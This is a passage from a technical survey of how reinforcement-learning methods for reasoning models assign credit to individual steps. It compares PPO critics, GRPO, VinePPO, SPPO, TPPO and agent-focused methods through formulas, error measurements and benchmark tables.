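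Shan and colleagues found that larger critics didn't solve the problem, with similar errors from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They held the policy fixed, tuned the learning rate and amount of training for each size, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. Runs of the same size differed sharply. In a separate comparison, an ordinary critic had a mean squared error of 0.067 on problems like those it had trained on, or a typical error of about 0.26. Noise from the 16 continuations explains at most 0.016 of the 0.067. On 500 problems from MATH, the mean squared error was 0.131.

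The results for direction are worse. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues tested PPO's critic at five points in training, each time on 512 responses to the same 64 problems. They checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the sampled success rate between neighbouring prefixes, excluding pairs with identical success rates. Agreement was 50.3% at update 100 and 45.9% at update 500. Neighbouring prefixes were a tenth of a response apart, which can be hundreds of tokens, and this should have made the direction easier to judge.

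Agreement can fall below 50% without the critic consistently mistaking good steps for bad ones, for example if the success rate rose slightly more often than it fell while the critic's estimates tended to drift downwards. The changing policy can't explain the whole failure, because agreement was still only 50.5% when Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained a critic on it. It was 51.2% when they kept only changes larger than one standard error. Both 95% confidence intervals include 50%.

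Training a policy on these local estimates tests whether they contain useful information. Manvi and colleagues trained an ordinary critic once on a large set of stored responses, then used it to train a policy on 1,024 further responses. When lambda is 0, nearly every score is the critic's estimated change in value at a single token. With this setting, accuracy rose only from 9.5% to 11.5% on the 2025 AIME and fell from 72.4% to 71.5% on 500 MATH problems. With the same critic and lambda at 0.99, accuracy rose to 17.3% and 78.9%, respectively.

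This seems to conflict with the VC-PPO result, where the policy learned more at lambda 0.95 than at lambda 1, even though at 0.95 the final reward hardly reached most tokens. But a lambda of 0.95 combines estimated changes in value over about 20 tokens, so a critic can still be useful if its estimates change slightly late. VC-PPO's model was also nearly 20 times as large. An ordinary critic may contain some information about stretches of text but almost none about single tokens.

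### Where in a response the errors occur

Studies disagree about which part of a response critics judge least accurately. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic's average absolute error grew as the reasoning progressed. They suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. Their experiments with sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, fit this explanation. PPO did not benefit from more varied responses, and its training diverged at the highest temperature.

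Manvi and colleagues found the opposite at the end of responses. Their ordinary critic's squared error was 0.17 in the first third of a response, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last. The middle figure is worse than a critic would get by always predicting 0.5, which keeps the squared error at or below 0.25. The figures are rough because they come from nine prefixes in each of 16 responses, with eight continuations per prefix.

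Differences in the experiments may explain the disagreement. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and went through the same questions eight times, so their critic could learn roughly how hard each question was and start with a good estimate. Manvi and colleagues' critic went through its data once, and its responses could run to 32,000 tokens. Long responses often end by restating and checking an answer, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The two papers also use different measures. True values tend towards 0 or 1 near the end, so a critic that keeps giving estimates around 0.5 will have a growing absolute error even if it has learned at least as much about late steps as about early ones.

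*SPPO* describes a "tail effect" that fits the low error late in responses. Wang and colleagues plotted a critic's estimates along correct and incorrect responses to ten randomly chosen problems. The curves for the two groups typically overlapped until the last few tokens, which suggests that the critic could distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones only once the answer was nearly written.

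These plots have no sampled reference values, and overlapping curves are not always a mistake. Let Δ be the critic's average estimate for prefixes of responses that end correctly, minus its average for prefixes of those that fail. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, prove that the critic's squared error in predicting the final reward *R* is at least

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\,(1-\Delta)^2$$

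A critic with no gap between the two groups therefore predicts no better than a constant. But an exact critic also has a small gap early in a response. For prefixes at the same position in responses to one problem with success rate *p*, its gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{p(1-p)}$$

The gap is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the response has settled so far. It is zero at the prompt, because every response starts from the same value. If *p* is 0.5 and at some later point half the responses have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the gap is 0.64.

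Whether the tail effect is an error therefore depends on when the outcomes were settled. Yang and colleagues' measurements on MATH suggest that outcomes can be settled well before the end, since more than a third of the tokens in their responses came after success was practically certain. If the problems in *SPPO* were similar, an exact critic would have separated the two groups much earlier. Wang and colleagues also object that scores vanish once the critic's estimate reaches the final reward. An exact critic would behave the same way, because tokens that come after the outcome is settled should get no credit for it.

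### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics. Shan and colleagues also tested an ordinary critic on graduate-level science questions, where its mean squared error was 0.058, but that error is averaged over all prefixes, so it is weak evidence of how well the critic judges single steps. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters and the critics at most 14 billion, so much larger models might behave differently.

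None of the tests measures the effect of a single token. Even the most fine-grained comparison, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses whole steps. If a mistake and its correction both fall between two neighbouring prefixes in *TPPO*, a critic that reacted correctly to each could still appear wrong about the direction of the small net change.

Noise can also make an unimportant step look decisive. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, the policy adds 2 to the fraction (4 + 3*c*)/7. Writing the 2 as 14/7 appears to lower the chance of success by 0.3, and putting everything over one denominator appears to raise it by 0.4, although both steps are correct and routine. If these figures come from the method's usual nine continuations per prefix, the standard error of each change could be as large as 0.24. Such random noise pushes scores for order and direction towards chance, so the published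 figures probably understate how good ordinary critics are. It is hard to say by how much, but the improved critic in *TPPO* also reached only 53.9% on the fixed policy with small changes left out.

### One target and many surface cues

A likely reason trained critics judge single steps poorly is that their training target is the same final reward at every position of a response. With enough data, a critic can still learn every local difference in value, but missing a small one adds little to the squared error.

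Suppose a prefix has a true value of 0.5. The final reward is 1 or 0, so even an exact estimate has an average squared error of 0.25. Missing a typical step's effect of 0.07 adds about 0.005 to that error. Estimating 0.5 for a problem whose true value is 0.9 adds 0.16, more than 30 times as much. Training therefore rewards the critic mainly for recognizing which problems are difficult, and explained variance mainly measures the same ability.

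Manvi and colleagues trained a critic, which saw only the prefix, to copy a stronger critic's estimates. Those estimates vary from token to token and are much less noisy than final rewards. On new responses, the trained critic's estimates had a correlation of only 0.57 with the stronger critic's. This suggests that noisy targets are not the only obstacle, although the test measured agreement with another critic rather than with sampled outcomes.

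Smoothing is harder to isolate. Kazemnejad and colleagues give a real example of the kind of cliff that Shao and Cheng describe. In one problem, *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 3 and *g*(*f*(*x*)) = 5 − 4*x*, and the task is to find *g*(4). The policy set out to find *f*(*x*) when *x* is 4, instead of *x* when *f*(*x*) is 4. The two steps are worded almost identically, but the wrong one lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.6.

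The average results are compatible with smoothing but don't establish it. In *SPPO*, Wang and colleagues trained a critic to estimate only the success rate on each prompt and tested it on 200 prompts, with 64 attempts at each. The critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rates. It predicted about 0.5 for problems that the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for problems that the policy almost always solved. Smoothing would produce this pattern, but so would cautious predictions by a critic that couldn't tell how hard the problems were. A better test would use pairs of prefixes that differ by a few words but have very different sampled success rates.

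Shao and Cheng also suggest that a critic may learn surface patterns that correlate with success instead of the underlying logic. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two responses consistent with this. The critic's estimate didn't fall at the mistake that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that produced it.

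The paper attributes this pattern to the training objective, because a value is the chance that the final answer is correct, not the chance that the current step is. The two do differ, but the difference doesn't explain the pattern well. An exact value falls at any mistake that lowers the chance of success, even if the policy hasn't detected the mistake yet. It rises when the policy reaches a correct conclusion that raises that chance, and a later sentence confirming the conclusion usually adds little. A critic whose estimate rises only after words such as "this checks out" is probably relying on the policy's own assessment because it can't check the step itself.

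### Too little computation or too little information

Shan and colleagues suggest that ordinary critics can't compute enough in one pass. Their complexity argument relies on a result about transformers, the networks behind most language models. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute. Most researchers believe that this class doesn't include all the value calculations in the construction that Shan and colleagues cite. Adding or widening layers doesn't change this if the number of layers stays fixed as the problems grow.

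This limit may matter little for ordinary mathematics. It concerns exact values in the worst case, whereas a useful critic only needs good approximations on typical problems. It also concerns the values of the best possible policy, not the policy in training. Some steps need hardly any computation to judge. In the response about 7¹⁰², simple arithmetic shows that 4 × 25 + 3 is not 102. The argument applies better when the outcome depends on a long calculation that the policy has not written yet.

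Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning in text gives a critic the extra power the theory describes only if the amount of text can grow with the problem, whereas real critics have a fixed budget. The similar errors of small and large critics fit the theory better than the large differences between random seeds do. If the main problem were a limit on what the network can represent, critics of the same size should fail in similar ways whatever the seed, so unstable training probably contributes too.

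Manvi and colleagues put more weight on missing information. When they gave the critic the correct answer to each problem, its correlation with the stronger critic rose from 0.57 to 0.70. The correlation was still well below 1, plausibly because the answer shows what counts as success but not how this policy tends to go wrong.

Liang and colleagues similarly argue for showing the critic other responses to the same prompt, each marked as correct or incorrect. They divide a critic's squared error into two parts: the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given everything the critic can read, and the critic's error in estimating the average outcome. Extra material can reduce either part. In their training runs with two models, the explained variance of ordinary critics levelled off below that of a critic with access to other responses. Explained variance is again pooled over all problems,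 so it doesn't show whether the critic judged single steps better.

For a fixed policy, however, other responses can't reduce the first part. The program samples them independently, so once the prefix is known, they don't change the probability that a continuation succeeds. Neither can the correct answer, because the prompt already determines it. Any benefit must come from reducing the second part, by helping the critic work out something it could not extract from the prefix. In that sense, missing information and insufficient computation overlap, because a critic that could solve the problem itself would need the answer much less.

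The policy's habits depend on its parameters, which are not in the prefix and keep changing during training. A critic has to learn these habits from past outcomes or infer them from the text, and stronger reasoning alone doesn't replace knowledge of them. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model, to estimate the 8-billion-parameter policy's chance of success from partial solutions. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. When they told it the policy's size and average success rate, the error fell to 0.129, still about twice that of the ordinary critic trained on the policy's outcomes.

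## Giving every token the same score

Ordinary critics are little better than chance at judging single steps, so many developers train reasoning models without one. GRPO and similar methods give every token of a response the same score and rely on large numbers of responses to separate good steps from bad ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists what GRPO removes: a second full-size network, the optimizer's stored data for that network, and a training loss that can go wrong. According to the guide, this cuts the memory needed for a training run by close to half, but the program must generate several responses to each prompt.

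### The score for right-or-wrong rewards

If a share *p* of a group's responses is correct, the mean reward is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so GRPO's score can take only two values:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a group of eight responses, the scores are:

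| Correct responses | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success gets a large positive score, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight responses get the same reward, their scores are all zero and don't change the policy.

The average squared score is 1 in every mixed group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. That is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.01 when *p* is 1%. With large groups, the division makes the average update for a prompt twice as large at 50% and ten times as large at 1%, so GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √*p* for each prompt instead of *p*. This partly offsets the tiny value changes on very hard problems, but only if the group contains a success. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand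 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one.

### How a uniform score can teach individual steps

The policy solves the problem about 7¹⁰² in 40% of its attempts. With a large group of responses, every token of a correct response scores +1.22 and every token of a wrong one scores −0.82. In the response where the policy makes a mistake and catches it, the tokens containing the mistake score +1.22, the same as those containing the key idea.

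The policy can still learn to avoid the slip, because most responses that contain it fail. Suppose 1,000 responses reach the key idea, and 50 of them then divide 102 by 4 incorrectly:

| Next step | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 5 | 45 | −0.61 |
| Correct division | 845 | 105 | +1.00 |

The slip occurs in 0.6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so its average score is negative. In general, if responses that pass through a prefix succeed with probability *V*, their average score is (*V* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The score for a token therefore exceeds the average score at its prefix by

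$$\frac{V(s') - V(s)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is the value change on a different scale. The average at the prefix is the same whichever token comes next, so it drops out of the update like any other baseline.

A token becomes more likely if it makes up a larger share of the successful continuations from its prefix than of the failed ones. A positive average score is not enough. For example, a step that lowered the value from 0.85 to 0.60 would still average +0.41, because 0.60 is above the prompt's success rate of 0.40. But the average score across all continuations from the same prefix is +0.92, so the policy would learn to take the step less often.

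Some of this averaging happens within a single group. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and three of the eight open with the same sentence, but only one of those three is correct. The sentence gets +1 once and −1 twice, for a total of −1. Giving it (1/3 − 1/2)/0.5 = −0.33 three times would produce the same update, and the 1/3 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value after that sentence. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this holds for any group, provided that all tokens in the group have equal weight and the program makes one update per batch. The paper concludes that GRPO contains a hidden process reward model, which is a model that scores each step.

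How much this helps depends on how long responses stay identical. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had shared openings. But a shared opening can be a single token, and the responses had at most 4,096 tokens. Once a response diverges from the rest of its group, all its remaining tokens get the plain response score. The shared part grew during training, as the policy's responses became less varied.

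Sullivan and Koller consider it a flaw that an opening shared by three responses gets three times the weight, and they propose dividing by the number of responses that share it. This change raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 53.9% to 57.4%, though the stated margin of error on the 2024 AIME alone is about 9 points. The extra weight is correct if the aim is to raise the average reward, because the policy writes common openings more often. Removing it therefore changes what training maximizes, even if the result is useful.

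### Noise and misplaced blame

When the policy makes an error and doesn't correct it, the tokens for the set-up and the key idea get the same score of −0.82 as the error. Shan and colleagues use a similar response, with sound early steps and a later error, to argue that uniform scores could limit what training can achieve.

Other responses correct this misplaced blame, but the number needed depends on the size of the step's effect. The key idea raises the value by 0.43, which is 0.88 on GRPO's scale. The noise in a single score is about 1, so a handful of responses are enough to show that the idea helps. On a problem the policy solves half the time, a token that raises the value by 0.005 has an effect of only 0.01 on that scale. The average effect would equal its standard error only after about 10,000 responses through the same prefix. No prefix occurs that often in training, so the policy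 can learn such small effects only by generalizing from similar tokens elsewhere.

Longer responses also make the whole update noisier. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrects an earlier statement that treating each token as an action produces more variance than treating the whole response as one. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum over tokens. With only a final reward *R*, both approaches give the same estimate:

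$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t, \qquad S_t = \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The variance of this sum contains *T* variances and *T*(*T* − 1)/2 covariances, so Jang concludes that it grows with the square of the length in the worst case. For a reward between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues give a tighter upper bound that grows only in proportion to *T*. Their bound holds because each $S_t$ averages zero given its prefix, so the gradients at different tokens are uncorrelated, and multiplying their sum by a reward of at most 1 can't increase its average squared length. If tokens are equally noisy, the standard deviation can be up to four times as large for a 16,000-token response as for a 1,000-token one.

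A better baseline can reduce this noise without a critic. The group mean is not the best choice, because some responses have much larger gradients than others. Minimizing the average of $(R-b)^2\,\lVert \sum_t S_t \rVert^2$ gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert \sum_t S_t \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \sum_t S_t \rVert^2\big]}$$

which is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. If half the responses are correct, and the squared gradients of wrong responses are three times as large, the best baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5 and the average squared update falls by a quarter.

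Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compute a separate baseline for each position in the response. They weight each response's reward by the squared gradients it has accumulated up to that position. Computing these gradients exactly would be too expensive, so they approximate each token's contribution from the policy's probabilities $\pi_k$:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_k \pi_k^2$$

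This is close to 0 for a token the policy was certain to write and 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens. An earlier method used response length as a stand-in for gradient size, but Li and colleagues found that longer responses within a group sometimes had smaller gradients.

With Li and colleagues' baseline, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B-Base scored 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 25.3% with GRPO. Groups of four responses performed about as well as groups of 32 and used about a third as many tokens. The method makes averaging less noisy but doesn't judge individual steps, although Li and colleagues describe it as assigning credit precisely. Its baseline at a given position is the same for every response in the group, regardless of the text. No token in a correct response can get a negative score, so the slip is still rewarded.

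### Treating the whole response as one action

In *SPPO*, published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it treats the whole response as a single action. They call this a contextual bandit, the standard name for a problem with one choice and an immediate reward. They say this avoids the unreliable token-level estimates of ordinary critics, but that sampling a group of responses for every prompt makes training slow.

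SPPO gives every token in a response the same score, which is the final reward minus a critic's estimate of the chance of solving the prompt. If the critic predicts 0.40, the score is +0.60 for a correct response and −0.40 for a wrong one. SPPO needs only one response per prompt because the baseline comes from the critic instead of a group of responses. The critic's training loss is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more heavily than squared error does.

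According to a diagram in *SPPO*, PPO's variance grows with length and SPPO's doesn't. This holds for SPPO's score, a single number whose variance can't exceed 0.25 for a given prompt, but not for its update, which multiplies that score by a sum of gradients over all tokens. SPPO also keeps PPO's token-by-token probability ratios and clipping.

Nor does treating the response as one action remove a bias in this comparison. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary PPO at lambda 1, where errors in the critic don't bias the average update. The main difference between the two methods is therefore the baseline, which PPO estimates at every prefix and SPPO only at the prompt. At a prefix with value *V* and baseline *b*, the average squared score is

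$$V(1-V) + (V-b)^2$$

If we ignore interactions between tokens, a token-level critic reduces noise when its average squared error from the true value is smaller than the prompt-level estimate's. In the 7¹⁰² example, the true value just before the answer is 0.90. The average squared score there is 0.09 with an exact critic and 0.34 with an exact prompt-level baseline of 0.40. A poor token-level critic could do worse than the prompt-level baseline, which could explain SPPO's gains.

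Wang and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Ordinary PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.6 |

SPPO reportedly reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. The smaller critic cut memory use by 12.8% without lowering accuracy, which suggests that predicting a prompt's difficulty doesn't require a network as large as the policy. SPPO also matched or beat PPO on five simulated control tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

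Wang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with SPPO's critic loss to check whether the loss explained SPPO's gain. Performance collapsed, as it did with PPO's usual loss, and they stopped both runs after 500 updates. They conclude that SPPO does better because it treats the response as one action. The experiment makes the loss an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't test how good a baseline their token-level critic was.

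*TPPO*, a later paper by a different team, Wang and colleagues, found a much smaller advantage for SPPO. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with one response per prompt, SPPO scored 37.3% and PPO 37.4%. With eight responses per prompt, SPPO scored 38.0% and PPO 37.5%. They also found that the new loss improved ordinary PPO, contrary to the result in *SPPO*.

### PPO against critic-free methods

Papers that propose new methods usually include both PPO and GRPO as baselines. Neither baseline is the method that the paper is promoting, which makes these rows useful for comparing the two:

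| Study | Policy | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *SPPO* | DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, *SPPO* | DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7 billion | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, *TPPO* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, *TPPO* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.4 (VC-PPO) | 50.2 |

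GRPO performs slightly better than ordinary PPO and about as well as PPO with a pretrained critic. When Shan and colleagues repeated their comparison with several random seeds, the two methods again performed about equally. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap because their PPO setup used a badly initialized critic and a low lambda.

The amount of data also differs between studies. The training scripts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *SPPO* use 256 prompts per update, with one response per prompt for PPO and eight for GRPO. The extra responses may account for some of GRPO's three-point lead. In *TPPO*, both methods had eight responses per prompt, and the gap was about one point.

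Differences between training setups can be larger than differences between methods. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with GRPO scored 79.6% in *TPPO*, 87.2% in Shan and colleagues' experiments and 90.5% in Li and colleagues' experiments, which report the best score reached during training. The studies used different training problems and settings, so a one-point difference between PPO and GRPO could easily arise because a particular setup suited one method better.

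The result can also depend on when training stops. In Shan and colleagues' runs, VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but its lead shrank to almost nothing. SAO, the critic-based method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, performed about as well as an improved version of GRPO until roughly update 400 and then outperformed it.

### What released models use

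DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, which are models that work through many rounds of tool use. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models. But Z.ai switched to PPO, which uses a critic, for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters whose weights, according to SemiAnalysis, appeared in June 2026. GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that Z.ai split attempts into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group.

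*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the method behind the switch, gives further practical reasons. Agents' attempts vary greatly in length, and a group can't enter training until its slowest attempt finishes. By then the policy may differ considerably from the one that generated the faster attempts. Some environments also allow only one attempt at a task. These reasons hold even if the critic is bad at judging single steps.

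The SAO experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model and 128 responses per update. SAO sampled one response to each of 128 prompts, and GRPO sampled eight responses to each of 16. Standard GRPO collapsed at around update 160, so the main comparison is with a version of GRPO that used SAO's stricter clipping. On four mathematics benchmarks, with Python available as a tool, SAO averaged 83.6% and this version of GRPO averaged 79.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8% and this version of GRPO scored 27.0%.

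These results took careful work on the critic. The developers pretrained it on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers, which had caused most of the instability. Vanilla VAPO collapsed in the same setting. When they replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, giving every token the same score, training worked reasonably well but fell far short of SAO. SAO also sets α to 1.5, so the critic's local estimates affect the policy much less than in VAPO.

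The switch may not cover all of GLM-5.2's training. The technical report for its predecessor, *GLM-5* (2026), describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general abilities. The SAO paper mentions using the method in GLM-5.2's agentic stage but doesn't mention using it in any other stage.

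## Better estimates of what each step contributes

If ordinary critics give poor guidance because their estimates are inaccurate, better estimates should help the policy learn. Researchers have tried four main approaches: sampling continuations instead of training a critic, letting the critic reason in text, changing how the critic builds its estimates, and showing the critic other attempts at the same problem. All four have beaten ordinary PPO in published experiments.

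A better value estimate can help in two ways. When a step's score is the final reward minus the estimate, as when lambda is 1, the estimate is only a baseline, and a more accurate one makes the update less noisy. When the score is the estimated change in value, the estimates also determine which steps get credit. Only experiments that use this second score directly test whether local estimates can guide a policy.

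| Method | Source of the value estimates | Score in the main experiments | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Nine sampled continuations per step | Change in value over the step | Sampling |
| GenAC | A critic that reasons in text | Final reward minus estimate | About 300 tokens of critic text per segment |
| TPPO | A critic that adds up small changes | Final reward minus estimate | Almost none |
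| In-context value learning | A critic that reads other attempts | Change in value over one token | Up to 32 attempts per problem and a long context |

### Sampling continuations instead of training a critic

VinePPO removes the critic from PPO and leaves the rest unchanged. It splits each response into steps and has the current policy sample nine continuations from every prefix. The average reward of these continuations is the prefix's estimated value. The policy doesn't train on the continuations. Each token's score is the estimated value after its step minus the estimated value before it. If the two estimates are equal, the score is zero and VinePPO leaves the step out of the update.

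Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and on MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four cases, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. PPO scored 42.8% with the larger model on MATH, where VinePPO's lead was wider than on the easier problems. VinePPO's updates took longer, but it needed far fewer of them to match PPO's best result on MATH:

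| | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per update, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per update, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in updates | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer updates, each taking 1.87 times as long, would cut the total time by a factor of 1.5. For the smaller model, the average times per update give a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.0, so that saving is less certain.

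PPO ran at lambda 1 in this comparison because that setting worked best in a search between 0.95 and 1. Its average update was therefore correct despite the poor critic. VinePPO's average update is also correct, with any number of continuations, so it probably does better because its updates are less noisy. Suppose the values on both sides of a step are near 0.5. With an exact critic, PPO's score for the step has a variance of 0.25. VinePPO's score is the difference between two averages of *K* continuations, so its variance is 0.5/*K*, which is 0.5 with one continuation, 0.17 with three and 0.06 with nine.

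Kazemnejad and colleagues tried all three numbers of continuations with the smaller model. Accuracy rose with each increase, although even small numbers worked well. More continuations also shortened training overall, because the better updates more than made up for the slower sampling. VinePPO learned faster when responses were more varied, including at the sampling temperature where PPO's training diverged.

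Nine continuations still give only a rough estimate. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference value 70% to 90% of the time, compared with at most about 65% for PPO's critic. But if the true value is 0.5, no average of nine rewards can be that close, because the nearest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56. So most of the accurate estimates must come from prefixes where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

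The time savings also come from responses of at most 1,024 tokens. A longer response has more prefixes, and each prefix needs longer continuations, so the cost of sampling grows with the square of the length. Suppose a response has *T* tokens, each step has *L* tokens, and each prefix gets *K* continuations that average half the length of the response. For every token of the original response, the program then samples about

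$$\frac{K\,T}{2L}$$

extra tokens. Shan and colleagues use this kind of calculation to compare costs. With 2,048-token responses, 120-token steps and four continuations per prefix, the program samples 34 extra tokens per original token, and training takes 4.3 times as much computation as PPO. With nine continuations and a 16,000-token response, it would sample 600 extra tokens per original token.

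One way to reduce sampling is to concentrate on steps that probably went wrong. In *InT* (2026), the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, looks for the first error, and writes a replacement for that step. *InT* then fine-tunes the model on the text before the error followed by the replacement, before starting ordinary reinforcement learning. This method requires a reference solution and relies on the model to locate its own mistake, whereas VinePPO measures how each step affects the success rate.

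### Tokens, segments and turns

Another way to save sampling is to use longer steps, at the price of giving more tokens the same score. This does not bias the average update, because the value changes before a token act as a baseline and those after it average zero. (The rule for ending a segment must not depend on text that the policy has yet to write.)

Longer segments do add noise, because each token's score includes the effects of its neighbours. Shorter segments add noise in a different way, since the program has fewer continuations to spend on each prefix. Suppose it can afford *M* continuations for a response to a problem with even odds, and it divides the response into *N* segments with similar effects. The average squared change per segment is 0.25/*N*, nearly all of which is noise for any single token. Sampling adds up to 0.5*N*/*M*, so the total is about

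$$\frac{0.25}{N} + \frac{0.5\,N}{M}$$

This is smallest when *N* is the square root of *M*/2. With 900 continuations, the best choice is about 21 segments:

| Segments | Continuations per prefix | Noise from neighbouring tokens | Noise from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 43 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

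In this simple model, a unit of intermediate length works much better than single tokens or the whole response. Real effects are uneven, so the placement of the boundaries also matters. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), or SPO, estimates values by sampling at the ends of segments, and can place the boundaries according to where the policy was unsure of the next token. This makes sense if most of the change in the chance of success occurs at uncertain tokens, as Zhao and colleagues found. For long responses, SPO samples a tree of continuations, so that the same samples can be used to estimate the values of several prefixes. Shan and colleagues still count both SPO and VinePPO among the methods that need a lot of sampling.

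For agents, the natural unit is a turn, which is everything the model writes before the environment responds. According to Zhang, an attempt at an agent task often takes 10 to 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Sampling from the middle of such an attempt is also harder. Feeding the text back to the model restores what it has read and written, but not the state of a website or a set of files, so developers also need a saved copy of the environment.

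Some methods avoid this problem by comparing turns from attempts that the program has already sampled. If the agent reaches the same situation in several attempts and then acts differently, the later rewards show which action worked better. GiGPO groups turns in which the agent made the same observation. But the agent may see the same empty table in two attempts, having already found the object it needs in only one of them. HGPO therefore also takes the earlier history into account, which makes the comparisons fairer but leaves fewer turns in each group.

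*BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) pools turns from different tasks and from earlier updates to make up for this shortage. Hand-written rules classify each turn by the agent's progress and the purpose of its action, so picking up an apple in one task can count as the same kind of action as picking up a mug in another. The method first subtracts the average reward of each concrete situation, so that actions don't look better just because their tasks are easy. It also gives less weight to comparisons based on little data.

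The following table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that meets a customer's request.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 66.5 | 93.3 | 77.6 |
| HGPO | 92.8 | 71.5 | 95.4 | 78.5 |
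| BLPO | 94.0 | 74.0 | 97.1 | 79.4 |

Chen and colleagues took the figures for the first three methods from the HGPO paper. GiGPO adds comparisons between turns to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts, and this change accounts for more than half of the total improvement in every column. The later refinements add less, and the 7-billion-parameter model's results on WebShop differ by less than the spread between runs. These methods depend on situations that recur, as household rooms and product pages do, but prefixes in a mathematical solution rarely repeat after the first few sentences.

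### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC, keeps a trained critic but has it reason in text before it estimates a value. The critic receives the problem and a partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which GenAC divides by 10 to get the value. The prompt also gives the policy's size and its recent average success rate, because a strong model may be able to complete a partial solution that a weak one can't. The critic gives an estimate for each segment of about 120 tokens.

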